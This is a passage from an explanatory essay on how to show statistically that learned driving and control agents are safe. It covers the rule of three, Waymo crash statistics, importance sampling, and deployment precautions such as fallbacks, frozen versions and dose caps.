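The last step holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing that they are rarer than 1 in a million takes about 3 million. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

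An agent that fails during the test can still pass, but it needs more runs. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs with no failures, 4,700 with one failure, or 6,300 with two. A developer who repairs the agent after each failure and restarts the test may end up with a version that passes by luck. Among 20 versions that each fail on average once in 1,000 runs, about one will complete 3,000 runs without a failure.

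### Road deaths

Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied this formula to driverless cars, counting each mile as a run. In 2013, traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

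The table gives the miles needed to answer two harder versions of this question. It also gives the miles for injuries and crashes, which are easier to measure than deaths because they are more common (77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles).

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
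| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Ten years later, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven almost exactly the distance in the first cell, but with paying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. Its total at the end of March was just over 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so at that pace the fleet passed 275 million in early July.

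This still does not settle the question about deaths, because Waymo's record includes at least one. According to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him. If this crash counts regardless of blame, the required distance rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for a fleet that has driven mostly on city streets in places with little snow. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare deaths statistically.

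The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The published differences imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected at the human rate, and about 3 serious ones, compared with 58. The newest peer-reviewed analysis, published in 2025 by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo summarises its results as 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions.

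These figures come from Waymo itself, but an outside study found similar results. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicates and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, nearly the same reduction as Waymo had reported.

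Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where they had driven little. The institute could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

Raw crash counts are much harder to interpret. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal reports, under a definition that includes any physical contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour, and most human drivers would never report a collision that minor.

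Critics quoted by Infobae object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall. The human figures still include tired and drunk drivers. I find the injury evidence convincing for the cities and years it covers. However, Waymo's driving system was not trained purely by trial and error, so its record doesn't show that an agent trained by self-play alone would be safe.

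### Simulated drivers and people

The self-play agents of Cornelisse and colleagues collided in 0.44% of nine-second scenes. If a car averages 36 kilometres per hour, it covers 90 metres in nine seconds, which gives one collision per 0.09 / 0.0044 ≈ 20 kilometres. At twice the speed, it would be one per 41 kilometres.

The paper cites human crash rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. People drive about 39,000 times as far between crashes as the agents by the first figure, and about 1,200 times as far by the second.

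The two human figures differ by a factor of 32, and harder streets explain only part of the difference. The San Francisco figure comes from ride-hailing drivers and includes minor crashes that never reached the police. The simulator's standard is even stricter, because it records a collision whenever the rectangles around two cars touch, however gently. It also removes cars that reach their goal, so many drive for less than nine seconds. The true distance between collisions is therefore shorter than 20 kilometres.

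The national figure also counts crashes, while the agents' figure counts cars that crash, which makes the two harder to compare. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed cars. Waymo gives the American rates as 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The second rate, about one crashed vehicle per 490,000 kilometres, is the fairer comparison for a single simulated car.

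None of these corrections is nearly large enough to close the gap. Even if 99 in 100 of the agents' collisions were too light for anyone to report, the agents would still have a reportable collision every 2,000 kilometres. The comparison shows that these agents were far from ready for the road, but it would be too rough to show which of two drivers was safer if their crash rates differed by half.

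### Testing the dangerous moments more often

Most test miles are uneventful and provide almost no information about crashes. A tester can use a simulator to create dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road, then correct the results for the difference in frequency. This method is called importance sampling.

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the agent crashes in one of every 100 such cases. Its true crash rate is then one in a million trips. Measuring this rate to within about 20% requires observing roughly 100 crashes, which would take about 100 million ordinary trips.

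Now the tester makes a driver cut in on half of all simulated trips. In 20,000 trips, there are 10,000 cut-ins and about 100 crashes. Because cut-ins are much rarer on the road, the tester weights each crash by the frequency of cut-ins on the road divided by their frequency in the test, which is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or again 1 in a million, but the test took one five-thousandth as many trips.

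Danger in real traffic depends on what several cars do over many seconds, so testers first have to find the critical moments. Feng and colleagues trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to do this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). These cars drove normally most of the time and learned when a hostile manoeuvre would be most revealing. Since nearly all moments in traffic are harmless, the researchers removed these from the training data so that the network learned only from the critical ones. They then tested a real automated car on closed tracks among simulated traffic. They reported that their method produced safety estimates 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as ordinary testing.

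Such a method needs some idea of where the tested car is weak, which testers usually get from a simpler stand-in for the car. If the stand-in brakes late but the real car's weakness is changing lanes, the test concentrates on the wrong situations. In 2024, Yang and colleagues proposed using several stand-ins and adjusting each one's weight as test results came in. This made testing more efficient in simulated overtaking, but the test can still miss a weakness that none of the stand-ins shares.

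Suppose the example has a second danger that the tester has not thought of, such as a mattress in the road. It appears on one trip in 100,000, and the agent crashes on half of those trips. This adds 5 crashes per million trips, so the true rate is 6 per million instead of 1.

If the simulator contains no mattresses, the tester will estimate 1 per million however many trips are run, and more trips will only make this wrong estimate look more precise. If mattresses appear at their natural rate in the trips without a cut-in, the tester will see no crash involving a mattress in 95% of tests and will again estimate about 1 per million. In most of the remaining tests there will be one such crash, which counts 10,000 times as much as a crash after a cut-in and raises the estimate to about 100 per million. Almost every test is therefore wrong by a large factor, although the average over many tests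 is correct.

The correction also depends on knowing how common each danger is on the road. If testers assume that drivers cut in on one trip in 10,000 but the true rate is one in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low. Accelerated testing therefore reduces the number of simulated trips much more than it reduces the need to observe real traffic.

### New places, new neighbours, new versions

The rule of three assumes that future runs resemble the test runs. In May 2026, Waymo stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities because it needed to improve how its cars handle construction sites. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, no Waymo car in Phoenix had been in a reported incident related to freeway construction. Tens of millions of miles on the city's other roads could not show how the cars would handle freeway construction.

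Other road users can also change how they behave. In tests by Distelzweig and colleagues, one self-play agent drove through the same difficult scenes among three styles of simulated driver. It scored 58 out of 100 among aggressive drivers, 54 among normal ones and 44 among cautious ones. A tester who used only aggressive drivers, assuming they were the hardest case, would have overestimated the agent. On real roads, the agent itself may cause some of this change, as people learn that driverless cars give way and start to cut in front of them.

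Further learning changes the agent, so strictly speaking the count of test runs restarts with every update. If Waymo released a new version each quarter, each would drive about 50 million miles. Even if a version drove that far without a death, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human figure in the RAND calculation. Waymo combines all versions in its statistics because, it says, splitting them would leave too little data to detect differences. The combined statistics are a reasonable measure of the service's record so far. They are evidence that a new version is safe only if other tests show that the update did not make the driving worse. Waymo says it evaluates each candidate version separately before release.

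### What this means for deployment

The simplest precaution is to stop the agent from learning once it is in use, so that people rely on the same version that was tested. This was done with IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, though it had learned from labelled images, not by reinforcement. Its developers kept it unchanged during a trial with about 900 patients, and the US Food and Drug Administration then authorised it in 2018. The agency has since issued guidance that lets a manufacturer describe in advance how it will change a program and test each change. Gao and colleagues also separate training from use for robots. They require new network settings to be validated before release, and releasing the settings does not yet activate them on any robot.

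A simpler fallback controller can reduce testing as well as accidents. Showing directly that a whole system fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs takes 300,000 test runs. The designer can instead test separately that the learned controller fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs and that the fallback misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those failures. This takes 3,000 ordinary runs and 300 deliberately caused failures, though the combined confidence is somewhat lower, at about 90%. The method works only if the staged failures resemble real ones, and the saving can disappear if a shared fault, such as a dirty camera, gives both controllers bad input.

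Google described a fallback of this kind in 2018, when it let a learned system control the cooling of several data centres. The system proposed new settings every five minutes, and a local controller checked them against limits set by the operators. If something went wrong, the conventional rules for running the plant took over.

Driving has no fallback that is always safe. In October 2023, a driverless car from the company Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then pulled over, as it was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 6 metres. Distelzweig and colleagues reversed the usual roles by having a rule-based planner drive and a learned policy take over only if each of the planner's 15 plans would cause a crash, leave the road or make no progress. They tested the combination only in simulation, where it scored 57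 in mixed traffic, compared with 51 for the learned policy alone and 25 for the planner alone.

Gradual release limits how many people an undiscovered fault can affect. After n runs without a failure, the developer can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Another n runs under the same conditions should bring no more than about three failures on average, while ten times as many could bring 30. Waymo expanded its driverless service gradually, opening it to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, with a limited start in Austin in 2024. Each new city also tested the service on streets that the earlier mileage had not covered.

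This approach assumes that society can tolerate the first few failures, but for a power grid, even one might be too many. If an error could black out a city, the operator might want the probability of an error to be below 1 in a billion per decision. Showing this takes 3 billion decisions without a failure. An agent that makes one decision every five minutes would need about 28,500 years to make that many.

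The alternative is to restrict what any single decision can do. The MiniMed 670G, an insulin pump approved in the United States in 2016, adjusts a patient's insulin automatically, but its designers capped how much the algorithm can deliver. If glucose readings are missing, the pump switches to a fixed rate for up to 90 minutes. Its algorithm was not trained with reinforcement learning, but the same cap would protect a patient from one that was. The cap works because an insulin dose can be made smaller, whereas a car turning left across oncoming traffic can't make half the turn without ending up in the opposite lane.
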